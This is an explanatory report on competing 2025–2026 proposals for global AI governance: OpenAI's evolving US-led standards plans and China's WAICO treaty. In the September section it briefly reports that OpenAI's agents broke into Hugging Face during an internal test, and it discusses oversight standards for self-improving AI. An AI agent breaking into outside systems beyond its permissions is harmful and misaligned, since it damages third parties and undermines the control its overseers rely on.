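# A global AI organization: OpenAI's US-led proposal and China's World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025–2026

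## Background: international AI governance before the two proposals

International AI governance consists of the treaties, declarations and working arrangements that states use to try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Two plans for a single global organization in this field appeared in 2025 and 2026. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began advocating an international body led by the United States, with China as a member.

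WAICO has a treaty text and signatories, whereas OpenAI has restated its proposal in several versions and no government has adopted it as a statute. Whether Washington and Beijing could both accept either plan depends partly on what kind of body it would create and partly on what the two governments had already tried by mid-2025.

### What international bodies can require of their members

A treaty organization is a body that states create by treaty, usually with a permanent staff, a budget and a governing council. The treaty sets its members' duties, which can be extensive or minimal. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which looks to older institutions as models, includes examples with extensive duties. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accept binding rulings in trade disputes, and members of the World Health Organization are legally required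 to report epidemics. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957 and is the main model for OpenAI's proposal, sets safety standards and inspects civilian nuclear material. Even strong treaties depend on the support of their largest members. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until the body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can now stall the ruling by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear.

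Joining a treaty usually takes two steps, signature and ratification. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* gives the standard definitions. A government that signs a treaty subject to ratification shows that it is willing to continue the process. Its only duty at that stage is to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It consents to be bound only when it ratifies. The interval gives it time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, if the treaty allows it or all the parties agree.

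The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 European states, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. By October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. China had not signed. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls the convention the only binding international treaty on AI. That description fits the text but is premature, because the convention has not entered into force. *What Does AI Success Look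 Like?* (2026) more accurately describes it as non-binding as of March 2026.

The convention's duties are also loose. Parties commit to principles, carry them out through domestic law, and choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures" instead. Eight of the jurisdictions in the middle-power study had negotiated or signed the convention, but none took on a duty aimed specifically at general-purpose AI by doing so.

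An informal forum has no founding treaty and no power to bind anyone. Governments meet and make political commitments by publishing a declaration or a set of principles. Examples include the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market democracies, and the G20 principles that follow them. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* describes such a recommendation as a commitment to make best efforts. The recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, has a far wider consensus behind it but no more legal force.

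The Global Partnership on AI is a more permanent forum. Canada and France proposed it at the 2018 G7 summit. It started work in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including the United States, India and the EU, and had 29 members by the end of 2022. The OECD hosts its secretariat. Its expert working groups produce research and applied projects on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization. The partnership professes respect for human rights and its members' shared democratic values, and China is not a member.

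### Frontier models and the agencies that test them

Most of the dispute over a global body concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments officially defined the term at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That threshold rises every few months, so a body overseeing frontier AI needs people who can test models to keep track of which ones meet it.

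An AI safety institute is a government body that does this testing. Britain launched the first one in the run-up to Bletchley, to build what ministers described to the UK Parliament as public-sector capability for safety testing and research. It is now called the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows American science and technology policy. By 12 October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The agency did most of its work to date as CAISI.

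CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and works with AI companies through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the center evaluate models before release. The center mainly tests for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

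AI safety institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission formed a network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network is looser than a treaty organization and more technical than a summit. In its founding statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the members called themselves technical organizations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions. China is not among the nine countries, which are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

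In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its first joint guidance followed in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the advice on defining what a test is for, choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full ability, and logging results so that others can compare them. The guidance is voluntary and intended for outside evaluators. Each institute still answers to its own government, and the network cannot order any of them to test a model or hold one back.

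### Summits and US–China exchanges, 2023 to mid-2025

China set out its position two weeks before Bletchley. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 in a speech at the Belt and Road Forum, the summit of China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). In the full text (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023), China calls for familiar safety measures, including testing based on levels of risk and human control of AI. It also says that all states, whatever their size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt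 the supply chain. It calls for developing countries to have a larger voice and supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, a position it took nearly two years before WAICO.

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, as did the EU. The governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies. They took on no binding duties, and phrases such as "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" let each government decide what to do. Further summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi between 2024 and 2026 also created no binding duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists the results of the series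 as declarations, voluntary commitments by frontier companies, and the network of institutes.

The United States and China also held direct talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in California in November 2023 that their experts should meet. This was the two countries' only round of government talks on AI before the two proposals. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion candid and constructive, and added that the American side had raised concerns over misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In the Chinese account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China argued for the UN as the main channel of global AI governance and protested against American "restrictions and pressure". The two sides reached no agreement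 and set no joint task.

These restrictions were mainly export controls, which are government limits on selling or sharing technology abroad. The United States began restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. China wanted movement on this issue more than any other, but before the Geneva meeting an American official said that technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation" and that the talks were not about technical collaboration of any kind, according to *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a Reuters story published by CNBC Africa. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded more broadly that the two governments cannot fully separate AI talks from the rest of their relationship.

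These exchanges produced one narrow agreement. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China's official summary echoed the point. The agreement did not require either side to open a laboratory, accept an inspector or give up a model, and it has no procedure for checking compliance. It does show that the two leaders could agree publicly on an AI risk while their officials were fighting over chips.

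The United States and China cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue, neither with authority to regulate. Scholars had meanwhile proposed various models for a stronger institution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects many of them, from the International Civil Aviation Organization to the European physics laboratory CERN. It also raises the possibility that no central body will emerge and that AI will end up with a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping institutions, which fairly describes what existed by mid-2025.

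### Why the United States and China matter most

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models. A global body without the United States would have no authority over most of the leading laboratories. If China stayed out, the American side would have a lasting reason to refuse limits, because its main competitors would not be bound by them. A body with a hundred other members but without either country could still do useful work on training, standards and access, but it would have little influence over how anyone builds the most capable systems.

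Each government also fears rules written by the other, and each has expressed that fear in official documents. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the American testing center the mission of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping ensure US dominance of international standards. A March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026) lists tracking strategic competition with China among the center's focus areas. These documents give Chinese officials explicit grounds for their worries about exclusive groups and technological monopolies. To Washington, the Chinese initiative looks equally one-sided, because a ban on "unilateral coercive measures" would in practice prohibit American export controls.

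Turobov, Coyle and Harding, in *Moving beyond competition*, think this rivalry gets too much weight. They call the two countries the "primary contenders" in AI but object to treating one nation's progress as another's loss, and they recommend starting cooperation in practical fields such as health care, farming and cybersecurity. They draw on 714 policy documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, whose approaches they find complementary. That finding may well hold for those four organizations, but the study is weak evidence about what Beijing would accept, because 508 of the documents come from the OECD and NATO, and China belongs to neither.

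### Timeline, July 2025 to December 2026

- **26 July 2025:** China proposes WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- **26 August 2025:** The UN General Assembly creates its scientific panel and global dialogue on AI.
- **May 2026:** OpenAI executive Chris Lehane says the company would support a US-led global body with China as a member.
- **16 July 2026:** Twenty-nine states sign the WAICO treaty in Shanghai.
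- **September 2026:** The United States and China agree on a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents.
- **December 2026:** The OpenAI proposal still has no government behind it as a statute.

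## What OpenAI proposed between May and September 2026

Between May and September 2026, OpenAI described its proposal in a press briefing, a policy paper, several posts on its website, a newspaper article and a speech to the UN Security Council, but never set it out in a single document. The versions differ on what the body would do and who could join. In May OpenAI proposed a global organization with China as a possible member. By late September it was asking for technical standards that an American agency would coordinate with ten other countries, not including China.

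### OpenAI's earlier ideas, 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI had drawn the comparison with nuclear energy three years before the proposal. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a company post of May 2023, chief executive Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most advanced AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA. They described an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed their models. A month later, OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), a submission to the US Commerce Department, included a section on registering and licensing highly capable models, though the company ruled out licences in September 2026.

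OpenAI also presented AI as a contest between political systems. According to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Altman described a race between a democratic vision of AI and an authoritarian one in a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, with the United States on one side and China and Russia on the other. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America was competing with a Chinese Communist Party "determined to become the global leader by 2030". It compared the risk of relying on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to that of relying on Huawei equipment.

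OpenAI had suggested most parts of its 2026 proposal by that winter. In November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) suggested that if superintelligent systems arrived quickly, the company would probably need to work closely with the executive branch and related agencies of several countries, "such as the various safety institutes". OpenAI also thought safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. At the New Delhi summit in early 2026, Altman said the world might need "something like an IAEA" that could respond rapidly to events, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. In May, OpenAI added the suggestion that China might take part.

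### Lehane's briefing of 13 May

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said on 13 May 2026 that the United States could use its lead in AI to create a global governance mechanism to make AI systems safer and more resilient. He was answering a question about the summit between President Trump and President Xi, at a meeting with reporters in OpenAI's Washington office. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported his remarks that evening, hours before the two presidents met in Beijing, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reprints the full story. Lehane said the organization could resemble the IAEA, which has China as a member and sets safety standards for nuclear energy. One way to build it would be to connect CAISI, the US testing center, with other countries' safety institutes,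 an idea OpenAI had already raised with people in Washington.

The phrase "led by the U.S. and including China as a member" is the reporter's summary. Lehane himself spoke more tentatively of an opportunity to build something global and have countries, "including China, potentially participate". Accounts that make China a "co-equal" partner in the plan are wrong, because Lehane put the United States in the lead and said only that China might participate.

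His two suggestions would also have led to different memberships. China belongs to the IAEA, but the existing network of safety institutes had no Chinese member. If the US government had linked CAISI to that network, China would have been left out until the other members admitted it, and Lehane did not explain how that would happen.

At the same briefing he asked for a law requiring government researchers to evaluate the most advanced models, so that the researchers could test them in a classified setting. The administration was then drafting an executive order that relied on voluntary review. It had not asked for the leadership of a global body that OpenAI was offering, and White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

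### June: a federal blueprint and a body that could slow development

Three weeks later the company published its most detailed policy text of the period, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June. It proposes US federal legislation, most of it concerning CAISI. Once the center had enough staff and expertise, Congress would require developers to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI would report on the dangers and recommend safeguards, but it could not "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI is a small agency, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a think tank's marked-up critique of the plan, points out that the review process would be only as effective as CAISI's ability to keep pace with every frontier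 release.

In the blueprint, OpenAI asks "democratic nations" to develop compatible safety rules, trusted channels for sharing information, and coordinated responses to serious incidents. The network of safety institutes would develop common testing methods and might eventually add confidence-building measures to help governments judge whether others were applying the safeguards they had agreed to. The first priority would be recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that speed up the development of more capable AI systems. OpenAI reasons that if developers and governments cannot measure how far this process has gone, each will suspect the others of being ahead and will hurry.

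China has no role in that passage. In the next one, OpenAI asks Washington to strengthen export controls and close their loopholes, and describes America's lead in computing power as "a frontier safety strategy". These controls were the measures China most wanted lifted. Three weeks after Lehane had spoken of Chinese participation, OpenAI was asking for more of them and offering Beijing nothing in exchange. A government can still negotiate with a rival while denying it chips, as the Biden administration did in Geneva.

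In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) supported a leading role for the United States in setting common international standards. It mentioned "international governance bodies" only as one of several more ambitious ideas that policymakers should begin to consider.

Five days later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, returned to the idea much more forcefully in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), a long statement of the company's plans. They called for an international body that could slow the development of frontier AI if needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Entering Its Third Phase, Shares Plan* (2026) describes the body's general purpose as reducing the risks of AI, and says the two men were repeating an earlier call.

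This is the most powerful version of the proposal, and it is hard to reconcile with the blueprint. To slow a laboratory down, an international body would have to know what the laboratory was training, judge the danger, and either order a delay or persuade someone else to order it. Six days earlier, OpenAI had argued that America's testing agency should not be able to hold back even a single model. The two positions are compatible if governments acting together in an emergency would hold a power that no technical agency should have from day to day. OpenAI did not make that argument, and it has not said who would decide to slow down or by what vote.

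### The G7 lunch and the *Financial Times* article

Altman took the idea to heads of government on 17 June, at a working lunch during the G7 summit in Evian, France. He was the first of the AI executives to speak. They discussed an international forum, possibly under American leadership, that would set standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Lehane told reporters afterwards that the countries and companies in the room were coming together around a forum for "the different democratic countries". The leaders of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea had joined the G7 for the discussion, but China was not there.

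Most of these governments were interested mainly because they wanted access to frontier models. The week before, the Trump administration had cut off foreign access overnight to Mythos and Fable, two models made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, because of security concerns. Lehane said he hoped common standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models".

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 governments set up that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate national financial regulators, and its decisions are not legally binding on members. China belongs to both the G20 and the board, so Carney's comparison allows for Chinese membership, which Lehane's phrase "democratic countries" excludes.

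Altman wrote up the plan in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a US-led forum with three functions:

- establishing accepted standards
- providing "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks"
- making the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules

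The forum would include government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would check the laboratories and guard against commercial pressures that could lead to "unsafe racing". Altman did not propose giving it the power to slow development that he and Pachocki had called for in June, although restraining a race would have a similar effect if the forum had any means of doing so.

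The wording on membership is the most open since May. Altman would admit those who "participate and follow the rules", a test of conduct that a one-party state could in principle pass. His nuclear example also suggests that such a state could join. Governments created the IAEA while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals, and Altman took this as evidence that rivals can govern a dangerous technology together. He did not say that China should be in the forum.

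Altman's other two models were global aviation safety rules and international financial standards. In both fields, experts agree on international rules and national authorities apply them. An airline can fly between countries because each country accepts the other's certificates, and banks in different countries hold capital according to similar formulas. This approach appeals to OpenAI because governments would get consistent rules without handing authority to a world regulator.

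The aviation analogy leaves out national enforcement. Aviation standards have force because a national authority can ground an aircraft or refuse to certify it. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have no such power over models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for something closer to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which SiliconANGLE rightly calls a more prescriptive approach. The IAEA comparison has a different weakness, because inspectors can examine an enrichment plant much more easily than they can see what a company is training in its data centers.

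Two weeks later Lehane (2026) narrowed the invitation again. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* quoted Altman's article but described the goal as a US-led global framework "built on democratic values". Under Lehane's plan, American states would first pass matching safety laws, Congress would turn them into a national standard, and the United States would then take that standard abroad. He wrote that a good national standard would also help build a "global democratic AI stack", a full set of chips, models and services from democratic countries. Other governments would have little part in writing rules that began in California, New York and Illinois. The post appeared on 15 July, the day before the WAICO signing in Shanghai.

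### September: from an organization to technical standards

OpenAI's tone changed in September, as its models improved and its researchers began to warn about AI-driven research. In his 9 September post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements for the most capable systems. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treated this as a reversal. The international part of Lehane's post concerns "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk, preserving human control, and deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

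That last item brought back the most radical element of the June plan, but without an organization to carry it out. Governments would agree on when to slow down, and presumably each would apply that to its own companies. Lehane accepted that meeting the safety bar might slow progress in capabilities. He wrote that the United States had to establish credible standards at home to lead internationally. He named no members and did not mention China.

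OpenAI was meanwhile prepared to start without governments. On 15 September it said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body. The companies were exploring a self-regulatory organization modelled on the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

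OpenAI set out its international plans most fully on 21 September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Its two main proposals are a mechanism to connect national and international standards for frontier AI, and common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. OpenAI also argues that the United States should lead. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, CAISI and national industry bodies would run the standard-setting, building on the safety institutes of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not on the list, which differs from the network's 2024 membership by adding Germany and India and leaving out the European Commission.

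The standards would cover three areas. The first is the measurement of recursive self-improvement, including how much of an AI company's research its systems carry out autonomously. The second is human oversight, such as which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. The third is a common way to classify, track and report incidents, with shared levels of severity. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*) that the company wanted the incident standards to apply to both pre-release tests and real-world events. During an internal test in July, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company presented the break-in as a preview of the risks of self-improving AI, though not as a direct result of such AI.

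OpenAI said the standards would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into its own law. It again cited aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards but keep their national authority. It also said the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models, which is hard to reconcile with running them through an agency whose official mission includes securing American dominance of international standards.

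China's absence from the proposal was conspicuous because, over the preceding weekend, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed a channel through which each country would notify the other of serious AI incidents. OpenAI's incident categories could be useful to such a channel, since the two governments would need to agree on which incidents warrant a warning before they could exchange warnings reliably. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, discussed the proposal alongside this outreach to Beijing. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether China would trust the United States to define global standards, a question OpenAI's post did not resolve.

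Altman spoke to the UN Security Council two days later. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and maintaining human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels among governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He said companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control.

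This was the only time in the five months that OpenAI put its case directly to a body that includes China, which has a permanent seat on the Council. Altman used terms that China's diplomats could have used, saying that no person, company "or country" should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. Swartz (2026), in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, saw a conflict with Trump instead, because Altman and Amodei were calling for global standards.

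### What changed and what OpenAI left open

| Date (2026) | Form | Main tasks | Participants | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Global body like the IAEA | Safety standards | Countries around the world, through linked safety institutes | Possible participant |
| 2 June | Network of safety institutes | Shared tests, compatible rules, response to incidents | "Democratic nations" | No role |
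| 8 June | International organization | Reducing risk, slowing frontier development if needed | Not specified | Not specified |
| 17 June | Forum | Standards, continued access to models | "Democratic countries" | Absent from the talks |
| 1 July | US-led forum | Standards, impartial analysis, access to technology | Governments, independent experts and others | No stated role |
| 9 September | Compatible national approaches | Measuring capabilities, deciding when to slow or stop | Not specified | Not named |
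| 21 September | Technical standards through CAISI | Measuring self-improvement, oversight, classifying incidents | United States and ten other countries | Not on the list |
| 23 September | Common standards and secure channels | Testing, verification, reporting incidents | Governments, infrastructure operators, experts | In the audience |

The proposal became more precise about technical work and less ambitious about institutions. In May and June OpenAI proposed an organization, but by September it mostly wanted existing agencies to agree on measurements. The change may be realistic, because ten safety institutes could begin comparing tests within months, while a treaty organization would take years to negotiate. Lehane said in September that he preferred action to "policy perfection". But a set of technical standards is much more modest than an AI equivalent of a nuclear agency, so anyone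 who judges the proposal by the May headline will overrate it.

No version of the proposal has a statute, a voting rule, a budget or a list of sanctions. OpenAI also never explained what American leadership would mean. The United States could host the secretariat and chair the meetings, or it could have a veto over every standard, which would be a very different offer to China. The company did not say who would choose Altman's independent experts, or what would happen if they found an American laboratory in breach. The only penalty in any of the texts, loss of access to technology for those who break the rules, is implied.

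OpenAI gave more detail on one part of its plan after September. It proposed a series of capability thresholds in a post that *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) covered on 1 December. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open the exact threshold and what a developer must do to pass.

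### A regulated company designing its regulator

Critics immediately noticed that OpenAI was helping to write rules it would have to follow. Most of the commentary on the June blueprint was about why OpenAI had written it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) called the standards plan that the executives took to Evian "obviously self-serving". The companies sell the same models everywhere, so they would benefit greatly from a single set of rules. Brookings still wanted the G7 to accept the offer, provided that governments and civil society have a role in the process and the result is enforceable. It gave the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and can blacklist countries that ignore them.

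In July, Brookings also warned against confining the work to technical questions, which would give companies "the appearance of accountability but without substance". The September call for technical standards, without licences or approvals, comes close to what Brookings warned against.

Several details of OpenAI's plans support the charge. Under the blueprint, a developer keeps the final decision on every release, and federal law would override state laws on the same frontier risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought the document was much better than he had expected, but wrote that an evaluation with a time limit and no power to block "actively helps frontier labs". He also worried that Congress would cancel the state laws and the federal government would then fail to enforce the federal one. OpenAI has a plain conflict of interest on recursive self-improvement,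 because it lists building an automated AI researcher among its main goals while asking for standards on that activity. It is also drafting its own framework for reporting misalignment incidents, which it hopes will inform federal policy.

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public gave critics another argument. The company announced on 8 June that it had filed confidentially for the sale, the same day Altman and Pachocki published their call for an international body. The timing proves little about motive, because investors like predictable rules but few would welcome an organization that could order a company to slow down.

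OpenAI's reply is that it wants governments to make these decisions instead. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated on 1 June that no single company or organization should shape the future of AI, and that companies building the technology have a responsibility to be open about the policies they support. Altman wrote in the *Financial Times*, as quoted by the newsletter The Rundown AI, that laboratories develop the technology but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". Lehane made the best case in his September post, arguing that frontier laboratories already set most of their own safety rules, so public standards and independent verification would reduce their power. He wanted the obligations to fall only on the few rich laboratories at the frontier and to spare start-ups, which answers the suspicion that OpenAI is trying to burden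 smaller competitors.

This reply deals better with who should adopt the rules than with who should draft them. The burdens OpenAI accepted in September do make it more credible. Lehane asked for binding national law and endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support. He also wanted developers to notify any organization whose systems their models break into. A company interested only in appearances would not have volunteered for that duty two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The international standards would burden OpenAI much less, since each government could ignore them and the company would not need anyone's approval under them to release a model.

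## How China's proposal became a treaty organization

China was finishing a treaty while OpenAI was still looking for a government to adopt its idea. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, and representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. WAICO would spread AI technology to developing countries and coordinate its members' policies and standards. It has no stated role in testing frontier models or slowing their development, the two most demanding tasks in OpenAI's various plans.

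### The proposal and the Action Plan of July 2025

Li made the proposal at the opening of the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. He listed a shortage of chips among the obstacles to AI's development, and said the technology risked turning into an "exclusive game" that only a handful of governments and firms could play. He did not name the United States, but he was clearly criticizing its export controls. He said China was willing to share its experience and products with other countries, particularly in the Global South.

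The Chinese government named Shanghai as the provisional headquarters and presented the new body as a supplement to the United Nations, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, spoke of drafting guidelines first and said membership would be open, but China had not published a charter at that stage, according to *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* in the Indian magazine Outlook Business. The article said China was offering training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, and described the organization as a counterweight to Western rule-making.

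On the day of Li's speech, China also published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most points concern development, such as building digital infrastructure, improving the supply of data, using AI in industry and public services, and helping poorer countries train their people. Under the plan, the UN remains the main channel for governance.

In one of the 13 points, on safety, China calls for a system to test and evaluate AI risks, for rules that vary with the level of risk, and for governments to share information about threats. China addressed these requests to governments in general rather than assigning them to the new organization. Still, testing was on China's international agenda a year before the signing, and China could have made it one of WAICO's jobs.

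### From Gyeongju to the signing in Shanghai

President Xi Jinping took up the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. He argued that WAICO would help make AI a public good for the international community. The United States is one of APEC's 21 member economies, but President Trump had already flown home after meeting Xi two days earlier. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) treats the speech as a step in the organization's history.

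The APEC leaders adopted their own AI initiative in Gyeongju, and few of them took up Xi's proposal. Among APEC members, only Russia, Indonesia and Malaysia joined China in signing the treaty the following July, and Vietnam and Brunei joined soon afterwards, according to the membership list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards policy for Europe's standards bodies.

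Foreign Minister Wang Yi said at a press conference in Beijing on 17 June 2026 that preparations for WAICO were accelerating and that all parties were welcome (Zhao, 2026). He was presenting a government white paper on global governance, which grouped WAICO with China's other ideas for reforming international institutions. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the organization as an example of multilateralism and a response to the Global South's call to narrow the digital divide. Also on 17 June, Altman described his forum to the G7 leaders at a lunch in Evian. The leaders of Brazil and Kenya were there, and a month later both countries signed the Chinese treaty.

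Wang signed for China on 16 July, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres among the guests, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi announced the organization the next day when he opened the World AI Conference. He called the organization "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said AI development should not be a "solo performance", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

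The conference was much larger than the signing. It drew 1,568 experts, including 11 winners of the Turing Award, the Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, notes in his analysis of the treaty that more than 100 countries sent representatives. The 29 signatories were therefore a minority of the governments represented in Shanghai.

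The claim to a world first in Xinhua's headline is partly justified. The Global Partnership on AI has members and a secretariat but no founding treaty, and the Council of Europe's convention sets duties without creating a new organization. WAICO would have a treaty, a council and a staff devoted to AI. On the day Xi announced it, however, it was only a text that governments had signed the previous evening and still had to ratify.

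### A body outside the United Nations

Guterres told the conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had announced in 2023. He added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". This was valuable support for China, but WAICO is an independent organization outside the UN system, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin Global (2026).

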